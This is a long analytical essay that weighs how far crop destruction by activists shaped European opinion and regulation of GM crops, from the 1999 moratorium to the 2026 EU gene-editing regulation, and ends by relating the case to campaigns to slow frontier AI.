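In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, Gaskell (2000) grouped respondents by whether they said GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Of the sixteen possible combinations of yes-or-no answers, only three were common. Supporters called GM food useful, acceptable, worth encouraging and not risky. "Risk-tolerant supporters" gave the same answers except that they did see a risk. Opponents saw a risk and answered no to the other three questions. Gaskell calculated percentages only among people in these three groups, the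 "decided public".

By this measure, opposition across the EU rose from 39 to 53 percent. It rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 33 to 53 percent in Britain and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece.

These figures overstate how many people became opponents, because the decided public shrank from 52 to 45 percent of all respondents. Among all respondents, opponents rose only from 20 to 24 percent, while the two kinds of supporter together fell from 32 to 21 percent. Had opponents stayed at 20 percent of all respondents, their share of the decided public would still have risen to 49 percent because there were fewer supporters. So about 10 of the 14 points reflect a loss of support, with former supporters presumably giving mixed answers or none.

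British polls by the company MORI show this more directly. In MORI's *GM Food Opposition Continues*, support for GM food fell from 31 percent in 1996 to 22 percent in 1998 and 14 percent in 2003. Opposition was 46 percent in 2003, and MORI said it had been steady at around half since 1996 (Taipei Times, 2003). If activists changed British opinion, they therefore did so more by making supporters unsure than by making neutral people hostile.

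### Where opposition grew most

Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, give the level of support in each country in four surveys. Subtracting it from 100 gives the percentage of the decided public opposed to GM food:

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | Change, 1996–1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | +30 | 76 | 88 |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 70 | +26 | 65 | 80 |
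| Belgium | 28 | 53 | +25 | 44 | 55 |
| United Kingdom | 33 | 53 | +20 | 37 | 52 |
| France | 46 | 65 | +19 | 70 | 71 |
| Portugal | 28 | 45 | +17 | 32 | 35 |
| Ireland | 27 | 44 | +17 | 30 | 45 |
| Italy | 39 | 51 | +12 | 60 | 46 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | +10 | 26 | 26 |
| Finland | 23 | 31 | +8 | 30 | 54 |
| Denmark | 57 | 65 | +8 | 55 | 58 |
| Germany | 44 | 51 | +7 | 52 | 70 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | +3 | 35 | 52 |
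| Sweden | 58 | 59 | +1 | 42 | 68 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | +1 | 53 | 75 |

The three largest rises were in Greece, Luxembourg and Belgium, none of which had a sustained campaign of crop destruction. Gaskell suggests that an intensive national campaign, whose effects included boycotts of GM food in supermarkets, may have caused the change in Greece. Belgium had its dioxin scandal a few months before the 1999 survey.

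Opposition still rose more in France and Britain, by 19.5 points on average, compared with 12.7 in the other thirteen countries. But of the 105 possible pairs among the fifteen countries, 18 had an average rise at least as large as that of France and Britain. Two countries chosen at random would therefore show a rise this large about one time in six.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If about half of the 1,000 people interviewed in a country belonged to the decided public, a change between two surveys has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. The small changes in Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands could therefore be due to sampling error alone, and the difference between the French and British rises is too small to be meaningful.

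The comparison shows that opposition did not grow only, or mainly, where activists destroyed crops. The destruction could still have shifted opinion by several points in France and Britain, or by less everywhere, since Greek television viewers could also watch French farmers pulling up plants.

### Before and after the main campaigns

The Eurobarometer also asked whether biotechnology would improve people's way of life over the next twenty years. Gaskell and colleagues turn the answers into an index by subtracting the number of pessimists from the number of optimists and dividing by the number who gave an opinion. In Britain the index fell from 47 in 1993 to 26 in 1996, and then to 5 in 1999. It fell 21 points in the three years before the campaign of destruction and another 21 in the three years that included it, so it shows no sign that the campaign sped up the decline.

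In France, by contrast, the index hardly moved between 1993 and 1996 (45 and 46), then fell to 25 by 1999. The French campaign could explain this fall, but so could the arrival of GM soya and the other events of late 1996. Italy's index fell further over the same three years, from 54 to 21, without a comparable campaign. Gaskell and colleagues point out that nearly all countries moved in the same direction at the same time, and conclude that the explanation is unlikely to be exclusively national.

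A poll that Monsanto commissioned found that British opinion of GM food worsened during 1998, the first year of heavy damage to GM crops in Britain. According to BioWorld, the share of people who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38 percent in October 1997 to 51 percent in September 1998, and the share who were extremely negative rose from 20 percent to a third. The pollsters' report, leaked to Greenpeace, described the decline as steady. This is some of the better evidence that the attacks affected opinion, because the change came before the surge of newspaper coverage in February 1999. But other events in 1998 may also have contributed. Prince Charles called for a public debate on GM crops in June, Pusztai appeared on television in August, and Monsanto spent the summer advertising its technology to the public.

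If destroying crops turned people against GM food, opposition should also have kept growing while the destruction continued. In Britain it fell by 16 points between 1999 and 2002, while activists were attacking the farm-scale trials. In *Climate change for biotechnology?* (2003), Gaskell, Allum and colleagues likewise found more optimism and less opposition after 1999, and argued that the British public was still open to persuasion. In France, opposition rose only from 70 percent in 2002 to 71 percent in 2005, although the Faucheurs volontaires were at their most active in those years. Over the same period it rose by an average of 12 points in the other fourteen countries. French opposition was already high, which left less room for an increase, but in Greece it rose from 76 to 88 percent.

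### What the newspapers covered

Most people who heard about the attacks did so through the news, so studies of press coverage can help separate the influence of protest from that of food scares.

The most detailed study covers Britain. For *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a report for Parliament, Durant and Lindsey (2000) collected articles from eleven national newspapers between 8 January and 8 June 1999. They name the controversy over Pusztai's potatoes as the trigger. GM food was the lead story in the national press and in broadcast news for over a week in February. Durant and Lindsey also list the events that had put GM food on the agenda in 1998. The list includes decisions by a supermarket and by the House of Commons restaurants to drop GM ingredients, English Nature's call for a moratorium and new labelling rules, but not the damage to about 40 trial sites that year.

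Durant and Lindsey measured the influence of BSE by counting the articles about GM food that mentioned it. Over the whole period, 13 percent did. The share was 25 percent in January, before the story became big, and fell as reporters found other angles. Durant and Lindsey take this as strong confirmation that BSE helped to set off the debate. Organic food or farming was also mentioned in 13 percent of the articles. They report no similar count for crop destruction, so its share of the coverage is unknown.

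Party politics was a major reason for the scale of the coverage. The leader of the opposition demanded a moratorium, the prime minister refused, and newspapers questioned the science minister's links to the biotechnology industry. Political journalists wrote roughly a third of the news reports, while science and technology reporters wrote only a tenth. Several papers also ran their own campaigns. The *Independent on Sunday* called for a three-year moratorium, and the *Daily Mail* called for an immediate one.

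Protest appears in this chronology mostly as a response to the row. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's residence when the story was already on the front pages. Vandalism comes up near the end, as one reason why planting trials had become difficult. But the study stops seven weeks before the raid at Lyng and misses most of the growing season, when there were crops to destroy. It is good evidence that the greatest burst of British coverage began without crop destruction, but it provides little evidence about whether destruction sustained the coverage in the summer.

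There is no count of articles for France, but *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003), a review by an INRA researcher, draws on articles, broadcasts and the campaigners' own material. Bonny gives campaign groups a large role and says that French opinion became more radical as the debate intensified. Bonny credits their press releases, petitions, leaflets, standard letters to politicians and food companies, lawsuits, demonstrations and well-documented websites. The groups reached people who were ready to listen after the scandals over contaminated blood, BSE and asbestos, and they had more credibility than the companies. In the 1999 Eurobarometer, 51 percent of French respondents tended to disagree that the biotechnology industry was doing a good job for society, while 25 percent tended to agree.

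Supermarkets influenced opinion as well as responding to it. In British focus groups, people told Gaskell's team that the withdrawal of GM ingredients had confirmed their fears that they had been eating unsafe food without being told. A retailer that acted to protect its brand could therefore reduce support for GM food in the next survey, whatever had prompted its decision.

### What the French thought of the destruction

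French pollsters asked about the actions themselves, and the answers depended heavily on the wording.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | BVA, 1,018 people | 78% felt solidarity with farmers' actions against GM crops |
| June 2003 | CSA, 1,002 people | 13% approved of illegal actions, 55% understood them, 29% condemned them |
| September 2004 | CSA, 1,000 people | 23% approved, 56% understood but did not approve, 18% condemned |
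| September–October 2004 | IFOP, 958 people | 46% approved of uprooting GM plants, 51% did not |

The first question, reported in Inf'OGM's *FRANCE* (1999), did not mention breaking the law. "Actions" could mean demonstrations or petitions as well as crop destruction, so the 78 percent reflects sympathy for the farmers' cause more than approval of their methods.

Noisette (2004), in *FRANCE*, notes that the two polls of autumn 2004, taken about two weeks apart, seem to contradict each other. CSA, polling for trade bodies of the seed and pesticide industries, first asked whether new plant varieties should be tested in the field, a question that is unrelated to GM crops but presents trials favourably. It also let respondents give a middle answer, that they "understood" the destruction, and more than half did. IFOP offered no middle answer. The two results are consistent if about two fifths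 of those who "understood" the destruction would have approved of it if they had had to choose.

As the campaign grew, approval rose by 10 points between the two CSA polls and condemnation fell by 11, even though the industry paid for the second questionnaire. The wording was not identical, so the rise may not be real, but the polls show no sign of a backlash.

People could sympathise with the activists and still want the law enforced. In the 2004 CSA poll, 62 percent thought it normal to punish those who destroyed trials, 57 percent wanted the trials protected, and 63 percent favoured holding GM field trials under state control. A year earlier, 60 percent had wanted President Chirac to pardon José Bové (Noisette 2003, *José BOVE : réactions à son emprisonnement*). Even voters for Chirac's own party were split, with 44 percent for a pardon and 47 percent against. A government that prosecuted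 activists and then treated them leniently was therefore close to what most people said they wanted.

The activists' goal was much more popular than their method. In a February 2008 poll conducted for the ministry that had suspended MON810, 77 percent of respondents approved of the suspension (Meunier 2008). No French poll on crop destruction had found approval above 46 percent when the question named the act or its illegality.

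Britain had a similar split. Ipsos' *GM Field Trials* reports in its headline that three quarters of the public did not want such trials, and the release also argued for more money for organic farmers. Yet The Independent's *Leading Article* on a Greenpeace raid said the group had chosen "the wrong means to reach the wrong objectives". Durant and Lindsey class The Independent among the papers that campaigned against GM food, though less openly than The Independent on Sunday.

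### Opinion since 2005

Opposition to GM food kept growing after most crop destruction had ended. Lucht cites Eurobarometer surveys in which the share of Europeans who disagreed that GM food should be encouraged rose from 57 percent in 2005 to 61 percent in 2010, while the share who agreed fell from 27 to 23 percent. New French trials had stopped by then, so few attacks remained to keep people hostile.

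Surveys show a large drop in concern about GM ingredients after that, but much of it probably comes from a change in the question. Ichim compares surveys for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in which 63 percent of respondents worried about GM ingredients in 2005, 66 percent in 2010 and 27 percent in 2019. The earlier surveys asked how worried people were about each item on a list, and the later ones asked them to pick the items that concerned them most. In EFSA's *Food Safety in the EU* (2025), which used the later kind of question, even the most common concern, pesticide residues, reached only 39 percent, so GM ingredients could hardly have reached 63 percent in such a survey.

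Their rank among food concerns is a fairer comparison, and it fell much less. They ranked seventh of 14 concerns in 2005, sixth of 17 in 2010 and eighth of 15 in 2019.

The surveys since 2019 are easier to compare. *The cost of food is weighing more heavily on Europeans today*, a Hungarian summary of the 2022 survey, puts the share concerned about GM ingredients at 26 percent, barely changed from three years earlier. In 2025 GM ingredients were not among the five leading concerns, the fifth of which was cited by 32 percent of respondents. EFSA's samples are large (26,374 interviews in 2025), but the question measures how GM food ranks against concerns such as microplastics or food poisoning, so people who still dislike GM food may rank it lower because they have newer worries.

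GMWatch reports that concern in 2019 was highest in Lithuania (45 percent), followed by Bulgaria and Greece (both 42 percent). None of these countries had a known campaign of crop destruction.

### Experiments on extreme tactics

Nobody has run an experiment on how people react to the destruction of GM crops. But psychologists and sociologists have tested reactions to disruptive protest for other causes, usually by randomly assigning people to read about milder or more extreme actions.

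Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six such experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). The movements included animal-rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump groups, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less if it used more extreme tactics. In five, they also supported its cause less. The effects were largely the same whatever participants had thought about the issue beforehand. People judged the extreme actions immoral, felt less in common with the activists and withdrew their support.

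These results apply to the group that carries out the action. A movement usually contains other groups, and its radical wing may change how people see them. This is called the radical flank effect. It can be negative, if the public blames the moderates for what the radicals do, or positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea in the 1980s in work on the American civil rights movement. Its moderate organisations received more money from outside donors as radical ones became prominent.

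Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), with 2,772 participants in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Everyone read the same description of the moderate group, but the radical group's tactics and demands varied. Support for the moderate group was higher when the radical group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, which made the moderates seem less radical by contrast. Radical demands alone did not increase support.

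### Evidence from real protests

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after November 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and the increase was associated with greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies did not measurably change. The study had no control group, because almost everyone in Britain could have heard about the protests, so something else that week may have contributed to the increase.

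In *Increase in Concerns About Climate Change Following Climate Strikes and Civil Disobedience in Germany* (2024), Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl compared people who answered a large German survey shortly before climate protests with people who answered shortly after. They found that concern about climate change rose by 1.2 percentage points on average. They found no group whose concern fell significantly, and the increase was largest when concern had been low in the preceding weeks.

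In May 2016, riots broke out in Barcelona over the eviction of squatters from a former bank while a survey was under way. In *If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd* (2019), Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared answers from before and after the riots began. Support for 15-M, an anti-austerity protest movement, was 12 points lower afterwards. Weak supporters and people without a clear position changed their minds, but core supporters did not. The riots involved both property damage and clashes with the police, so the drop can't be attributed to the damage alone.

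*The Impacts of Climate Activism* (2025), by Laura Thomas-Walters and colleagues, reviews 50 recent studies. It finds strong evidence that climate activism moves public opinion in its favour, and weaker evidence that it changes what politicians do. Most of that activism was marches, strikes and blockades, so the review is less informative about sabotage, which few researchers have studied on its own.

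### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Feinberg and colleagues asked about the group that acted. Simpson and colleagues, and Ostarek and colleagues, asked about a different group in the same movement, while Brehm and Gruhl asked about concern over the issue. The same person could dislike Just Stop Oil for blocking a motorway, think better of Friends of the Earth for not doing so, and worry slightly more about the climate because of the news coverage.

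Researchers disagree about whether anger at activists spreads to their cause. The psychologist Colin Davis described several experiments in *The Conversation* in 2022 in which hostile news reports made people think worse of protesters but did not change their support for the protesters' demands. Feinberg and colleagues usually found that support for the cause fell too. Their experiments varied what the activists did, whereas Davis's varied how the press described it. Most experiments measure opinion within minutes, and the effect may fade by the following week.

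The type of disruption also matters. Blocking a road delays thousands of people who have no connection with the dispute, whereas uprooting a trial harms a farmer, a company or a research team and leaves most of the public unaffected. Uprooting is also easy to understand, because the activists destroy the crops they object to. But it causes permanent damage, and people in an experiment like those of Feinberg and colleagues would probably judge it more harshly than a march. The target can change that judgement. After the first attack on the vines at Colmar, even some opponents of GM crops sided with INRA.

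### Which findings fit GM crops

The backlash that Feinberg and colleagues measured probably did less harm to the campaign against GM crops than it would do to many other campaigns. Someone disgusted by a ruined field still had no reason to want GM food. Bonny reports that in the 2001 Eurobarometer, 71 percent of Europeans said they did not want it and 95 percent wanted the right to choose. They could easily refuse it, because conventional food was on the same shelves at much the same price. Climate activists, by contrast, ask people to change their heating, travel and diet, so someone irritated by a protest has a ready excuse for rejecting their demands.

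Gaskell's results explain why GM food was so easy to give up. People accepted risky uses of biotechnology, such as GM medicines, when they saw a large benefit, and they saw little in GM food. In an experiment that Lucht describes, researchers sold identical fruit at roadside stalls in five European countries and labelled some of it "spray-free GM". At equal prices, the "GM" fruit made up about 20 percent of sales. When it was 15 percent cheaper and the fruit labelled organic was 15 percent more expensive, its share reached 33 percent in France and 43 percent in Sweden. Public opposition was widespread, but a small discount was enough to overcome it for many people.

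Brehm and Gruhl found that protest raises concern most when concern is low, which suggests that any effect of crop destruction on opinion was strongest at the beginning. In 1997 and 1998 many people had not yet thought about GM crops, and the destruction of a rapeseed field could prompt them to do so. By 2004 most had made up their minds. The surveys fit this explanation, since French opposition rose by 19 points between 1996 and 1999 but by only one point between 2002 and 2005, when the destruction was far more extensive.

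A positive radical flank effect is plausible in Britain, where the people who damaged crops at night were clearly distinct from English Nature, the Soil Association and the supermarkets. A demand for a three-year moratorium sounded mild compared with destroying crops. Greenpeace UK's raid at Lyng, however, made this distinction less clear. The effect is less likely in France, because the Confédération paysanne was both the radical wing and a recognised farmers' union that negotiated with ministers.

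Direct action probably had a small effect on public opinion, in whichever direction, compared with the overall change. The studies of real climate protests found gains of 1.2 and 2.6 points, while opposition to GM food in Britain and France rose by about 20 points in three years. The measures are not the same, and the effects of repeated protests might add up. But many such gains would have had to accumulate without fading to produce the whole rise. Opposition also rose more in Greece, where activists had no comparable campaign.

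Protest could also influence a government without changing anyone's opinion of GM food, if ministers expected trouble. The Taipei Times reported in July 2003 that a British government study of GM crops had warned of possible civil unrest if anyone tried to force the issue. The article also mentioned earlier protests by Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. Ministers still approved GM maize eight months later.

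## European rules from 2010 to 2026, after most destruction had ended

By 2010 activists had few GM plants left to destroy. Occasional attacks followed, but no country still had a campaign that ruined half its trials every summer. If the attacks had been keeping regulation strict, governments should have begun to loosen it in the following years, whereas regulation kept strict by voting rules, farm politics or public opinion should have stayed that way until one of those changed.

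This test can't show whether destruction helped to create the rules. A law that needed a large majority to pass also needs one to repeal, so it can outlast whatever produced it. Fear of attacks can also persist after most of them have stopped. A US Department of Agriculture report, excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), still listed the "threat of destruction by activists", along with difficult marketing conditions, as a reason why Europeans grew so few GM crops.

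### Bans without proof of risk

The first large change in EU law after 2010 made it easier for governments to ban the cultivation of GM crops. Under the safeguard clause, a government needed new evidence of risk to ban a crop, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found that no country could provide any, according to CAP Reform's *Overcoming the deadlock on cultivation of GM crops in EU countries*. The Commission therefore proposed in 2010 to let governments ban cultivation for other reasons. The proposal became law almost five years later as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015).

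The directive gives governments two ways to stop a GM crop being grown on their territory. While an application or a renewal is pending, a government can ask for its territory to be left out. The company has 30 days to insist on the original scope, and if it doesn't, the approval will not cover that country. If the company does insist, or if the government acts later, the government can impose its own ban on "compelling grounds" such as land use, town planning, farm policy or social and economic effects. Those grounds must not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. The government has to send the Commission a draft and wait 75 days, but the Commission's comments aren't binding. Both options cover only cultivation, so a government still can't keep out imported GM soya.

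Governments could use the first route from April to October 2015 for crops that already had approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016) lists 19 of the 28 member states as having asked to exclude MON810. Belgium asked to exclude it only from Wallonia, and the United Kingdom only from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Monsanto did not object to any of the requests. France had lost three court cases over its bans on MON810, but could now keep the maize out by sending a request, which it did on 15 September 2015.

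Governments' requests to opt out of growing GM crops did not follow the pattern of attacks. Latvia made the first request, and Malta and Cyprus also made requests, though none of the three had a known campaign of destruction. Even the Netherlands, which had consistently voted for approvals, asked to opt out, while England, where most of the British attacks had taken place, did not. World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation* reports that the US Department of Agriculture expected no change in cultivation, because the five countries that grew GM maize had not opted out. The directive mainly gave a secure legal basis to positions that governments already held.

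### Approvals that remained stuck

The new directive was also meant to speed up approvals, since a government that could keep a crop off its own land would have less reason to block it in other countries. Approvals did not speed up. Since 1998, the EU had cleared only one new GM crop for growing, a BASF potato for industrial starch called Amflora. It gave that approval in 2010, and an EU court annulled it in 2013.

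In 2017 the Commission asked member states to renew approval of MON810 and to approve two other insect-resistant maizes, Syngenta's Bt11 and DuPont's 1507. Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, reports in *GM maize for cultivation* that in the final votes 14 states opposed MON810 and 8 supported it, while 16 opposed the other two and 6 supported them. Neither side had a qualified majority in any of the votes. Some opponents also had scientific objections. In *Motion for a Resolution* (2016), Staes, Boylan and colleagues complained that the Commission's draft would let farmers plant MON810 five metres from a protected habitat, when EFSA had used 20 metres to illustrate how to protect sensitive moths and butterflies.

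The Commission can decide alone after a split vote, but more than seven years later it had still not done so, according to *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised* (Meunier, 2024). It told Meunier that it was considering "the way forward". Meanwhile, the old approval of MON810 continues automatically, and Bt11, for which Syngenta's predecessor applied in 1996, is still not approved. Divided governments and a reluctant Commission had stopped approvals in 1999, and they were still blocking them long after the French and British campaigns had ended.

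Meunier also calculates that the eighteen remaining EU states with opt-outs represented at least 71.5 percent in the Council's voting system. They could have removed MON810 from Spanish and Portuguese fields by all voting against it. They chose not to, which suggests that several governments wanted to satisfy their own voters and farmers rather than rid Europe of the crop.

Imports remain contentious too. On 27 April and 2 June 2026, member states failed to reach a majority for or against renewing the import approval of a herbicide-tolerant maize, and the Commission renewed it. The European Parliament objected in its resolution of 8 July, *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), as it had done almost a hundred times since 2014. These objections do not bind the Commission.

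### The lawsuit over gene editing

The Confédération paysanne had its clearest effect on EU law through a court case. Both the 1990 and the 2001 directives exempted plants produced by mutagenesis, which changes a plant's own DNA without adding any from elsewhere. Breeders had done this for decades with radiation and chemicals, which cause mutations at random, but newer tools such as CRISPR let them choose where to make a change. The union and eight other French groups challenged the exemption in French law, and the Conseil d'État asked the European Court of Justice what the directive meant.

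The court ruled on 25 July 2018 that the exemption did not cover mutagenesis techniques that had appeared, or mostly developed, since the directive of 2001. A plant with a single edited letter of DNA therefore needed the same kind of approval, tracing and labelling as Bt maize. Because the court was interpreting a directive, its ruling applied in every member state. German and Swedish authorities had told applicants in 2015 that certain edited plants fell outside GM law, but could no longer do so. Without the lawsuit, farmers or researchers in some countries could probably have grown edited plants with no GM permit.

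Destruction may have contributed a little to this case. From 2009 the Faucheurs volontaires uprooted herbicide-tolerant sunflowers that companies had bred using older mutagenesis methods, and called them "hidden GMOs". This helped publicise the exemption before the union challenged it. But the judges were interpreting a text whose basic structure dated from 1990, and an organisation that had never destroyed crops could have brought the same case.

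The victory also started the process that partly reversed it. According to the European Commission, the Council asked in November 2019 for a study of the new techniques in light of the ruling. The study, published in April 2021, found the GM rules unsuitable for some edited plants, and in July 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law.

### Italy's new trials

Italy allowed field trials of gene-edited plants before that law, under a route its parliament had opened in 2023. The University of Milan planted a first trial under this route in May 2024 at Mezzana Bigli, south-west of Milan. The plot covered less than 30 square metres and contained rice in which researchers had switched off three genes to make it resist blast, a fungal disease. Intruders destroyed the plot one night in June.

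That September, a company founded by researchers at the University of Verona planted five edited Chardonnay vines in the Valpolicella wine region. The edit was meant to protect them from downy mildew, which growers spray heavily to control. In February 2025 intruders cut the vines down too.

Neither attack led Italy to end its trial scheme. In 2024 parliament extended the scheme, which was due to end that December, by a year. By 2026 the government supported looser rules for the whole EU. Italy is not among the states listed in a Council of the EU record as voting against the new regulation or abstaining in April 2026.

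Two covert attacks on tiny plots are only weakly comparable to the French campaign, and nobody knows how many Italian researchers decided not to apply because of them. Still, the attacks destroyed two research teams' plants without changing the position of a government that wanted the trials, which is roughly what the earlier evidence would lead us to expect. Farm politics probably mattered more. Coldiretti, Italy's largest farmers' union, had helped keep GM crops out of the country but supported gene-edited crops, which Italians call products of "assisted evolution".

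### What the 2026 regulation changes

The Council adopted its position on the new law on 21 April 2026, and the European Parliament approved it without amendment on 17 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 26 June (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*) and came into force on 16 July as Regulation 2026/1388. Most of it will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the GM rules.

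The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the plant's own species or from one that breeders could cross with it. Plants with DNA from any other species are transgenic, and the old law still applies to them.

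To fall into category 1, a plant must have only changes that could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding. The regulation sets numerical limits on these changes. Using targeted mutagenesis, a developer may replace or insert at most 20 letters of DNA at a time, or delete any number. Each stretch that codes for a protein may have no more than three such changes. Longer insertions must come from the breeders' gene pool, and they must not disrupt one of the plant's own genes unless the resulting sequence already occurs in that pool. In total, a plant may have 20 changes for each copy of its genome, so rice, with two copies, may have 40, and bread wheat, with six, may have 120. The Milan rice, with three genes switched off, would probably qualify.

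Any other plant made with the two techniques falls into category 2. So does any plant edited to tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. These are the traits that most GM crops have had since the 1990s.

| | Transgenic GM crop | Category 2 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment under GM law | Yes | Yes, adapted to the plant | No |
| GM label on food | Yes | Yes | No |
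| Label on seed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governments can ban growing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permitted in organic farming | No | No | No |
| Length of approval | Ten years, renewable | Usually unlimited after first renewal | No approval, only a check of status |

A developer who wants to run a field trial of a category 1 plant will ask a national authority to verify its status. The authority will check the plant against the criteria but will not assess its risks. If the plant meets the criteria, GM law will no longer apply to it, so in principle the trial's location will not have to be published. Published locations had helped activists find GM trials. A public database will list every category 1 plant, but food made from one will not need a label.

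### Who voted for it

Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against the regulation in the Council, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. The other eighteen states voted in favour, including Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, the five governments behind the 1999 moratorium.

The margin was small. Blocking a law in the Council now takes at least four states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population. The nine states that did not vote in favour have about 33.5 percent, so the law would have been blocked if one more country the size of Greece had joined them. None of the six states that voted against it had a long campaign of crop destruction, while France, which had the longest, voted in favour.

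Austria, a consistent opponent since 1997, argued that dropping all risk assessment for category 1 went against the precautionary principle and the Cartagena Protocol, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. Austria also said that consumers had a right to know what they were buying. Friends of the Earth Europe made similar complaints in GMWatch's *Reactions to EU deregulation of new GMOs*, and the European branch of Via Campesina, the small farmers' network that includes the Confédération paysanne, said it would continue its struggle.

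Patents were the other main objection. In 2024 the Parliament wanted to ban patents on these plants and to label the food made from them. The final text only requires developers to declare the patents they know of, and relies on a voluntary code for licensing. Meunier's *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (2026) describes attempts by Greens, Socialists and the Left to restore the earlier demands. Their amendments needed an absolute majority of 361 votes. HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* records one that got 269 votes, with 357 against.

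In the debate Meunier reports, a speaker for the nationalist Patriots group said its members "remain opposed" to GM crops but considered edited plants entirely different. Pascal Canfin, a former French Green minister speaking for the liberal group, defended the law as giving farmers new tools. In 1999, politicians with such views would probably have been opponents.

### What had changed since 1999

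Gene editing had changed the scientific case for strict rules. Many edited plants contain no foreign DNA, so the objection that foreign genes are pollution doesn't easily apply to them. Laboratories cannot always tell an edit from a natural mutation, which makes labelling hard to enforce. EFSA, which did not exist in 1999, had found that some edited plants needed less data for a risk assessment than transgenic ones.

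Supporters also promised benefits beyond easier control of weeds and insects. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* mentions resistance to drought and disease, less use of pesticides and fertiliser, and more competitive farming. Companies and researchers outside the EU were already selling gene-edited plants, so governments could worry about falling behind.

Farm organisations were more united in support than they had been after the BSE crisis. In 2026 Copa and Cogeca, which represent the EU's main farmers' unions and cooperatives, called the regulation a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. GM ingredients had also become a slightly less prominent worry in surveys about food.

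All of these changes came years after attacks declined, and most had little to do with that decline. Governments relaxed the rules only for plants made with newer techniques and kept the old law for transgenic crops. According to the regulation's preamble, there is "no indication" that the requirements for transgenic crops need to change. If the end of the attacks had freed governments to act, they would have had no reason to limit the relaxation to newer techniques.

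### England outside the EU

England had loosened its rules first. Britain left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, and from 2022 the government let researchers in England run trials of simple gene-edited plants by notifying the authorities instead of getting a GM permit. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act, passed in March 2023, defines a "precision-bred" plant as one whose genetic changes could have come about through traditional breeding or natural processes. Since November 2025, companies have been able to apply to sell such plants and food made from them.

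The English law is more permissive than the European one. It does not exclude herbicide tolerance, and it requires no label on food, though the food needs a safety authorisation. It applies only in England, because the Scottish and Welsh governments did not want it. Transgenic crops in England are still under the older GM law, as they are in the EU.

The timing of England's reform suggests that EU institutions had been an important obstacle to looser rules. Crop destruction in Britain had been rare since 2008, but the government could not relax the rules while EU law applied to it. It changed the rules for trials little more than a year after it stopped needing other governments' votes. EU members that wanted looser rules, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, had to wait for a majority.

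### Lasting change or delay

The 2018 court ruling brought gene-edited plants firmly under GM law. Most of those likely to reach farmers will leave it in July 2028, so for them the strict rules will have been a ten-year delay. The lawsuit behind the ruling caused most of that delay. Crop destruction can have contributed only indirectly, by helping to sustain a movement that was able to go to court.

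Some older projects could also return in another form. The Fortuna potato, which BASF gave up in 2013, carried genes from a wild potato that made it resistant to late blight. A new potato with only those genes inserted, and no DNA from outside the breeders' gene pool, could in principle qualify for category 1. In that case, anyone who delayed Fortuna would have delayed blight-resistant potatoes of this kind by about fifteen years.

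The restrictions on transgenic crops have no foreseeable end, so "delay" is not an accurate description. The approval procedure, the labels and the national bans all remain. Companies have little reason to ask for changes, because they have mostly stopped developing such crops for European farmers. France has had no GM field trials since 2013, and the regulation does nothing to restart them.

Governments kept strict rules for transgenic crops for more than fifteen years with very little destruction, and Italy's government supported looser rules for edited plants even after new attacks. Continued attacks were therefore probably not needed to keep the strict rules in place. Whether earlier destruction deserves credit for those rules depends on how much it contributed to the 1999 moratorium, and events after 2010 give no reason to think it contributed more.

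## What the case suggests for movements to slow frontier AI

Some campaigners who want to slow the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) see the GM campaign as a precedent. In 2023, Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests, compared the two campaigns to find out whether protest could bring about an American pause in AI development within about five years. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops and surveyed six historians.

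Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a companion study of several technologies, estimates that protest raised the probability of the EU moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. If the moratorium was, say, 80 percent likely with the protests, it would have been 30 to 50 percent likely without them. The estimate rests on judgement rather than calculation. It covers the whole movement, because Harrison counts public advocacy as protest, including lobbying, petitions and supermarket campaigns. Crop destruction could therefore have had only a small effect even if the estimate is right.

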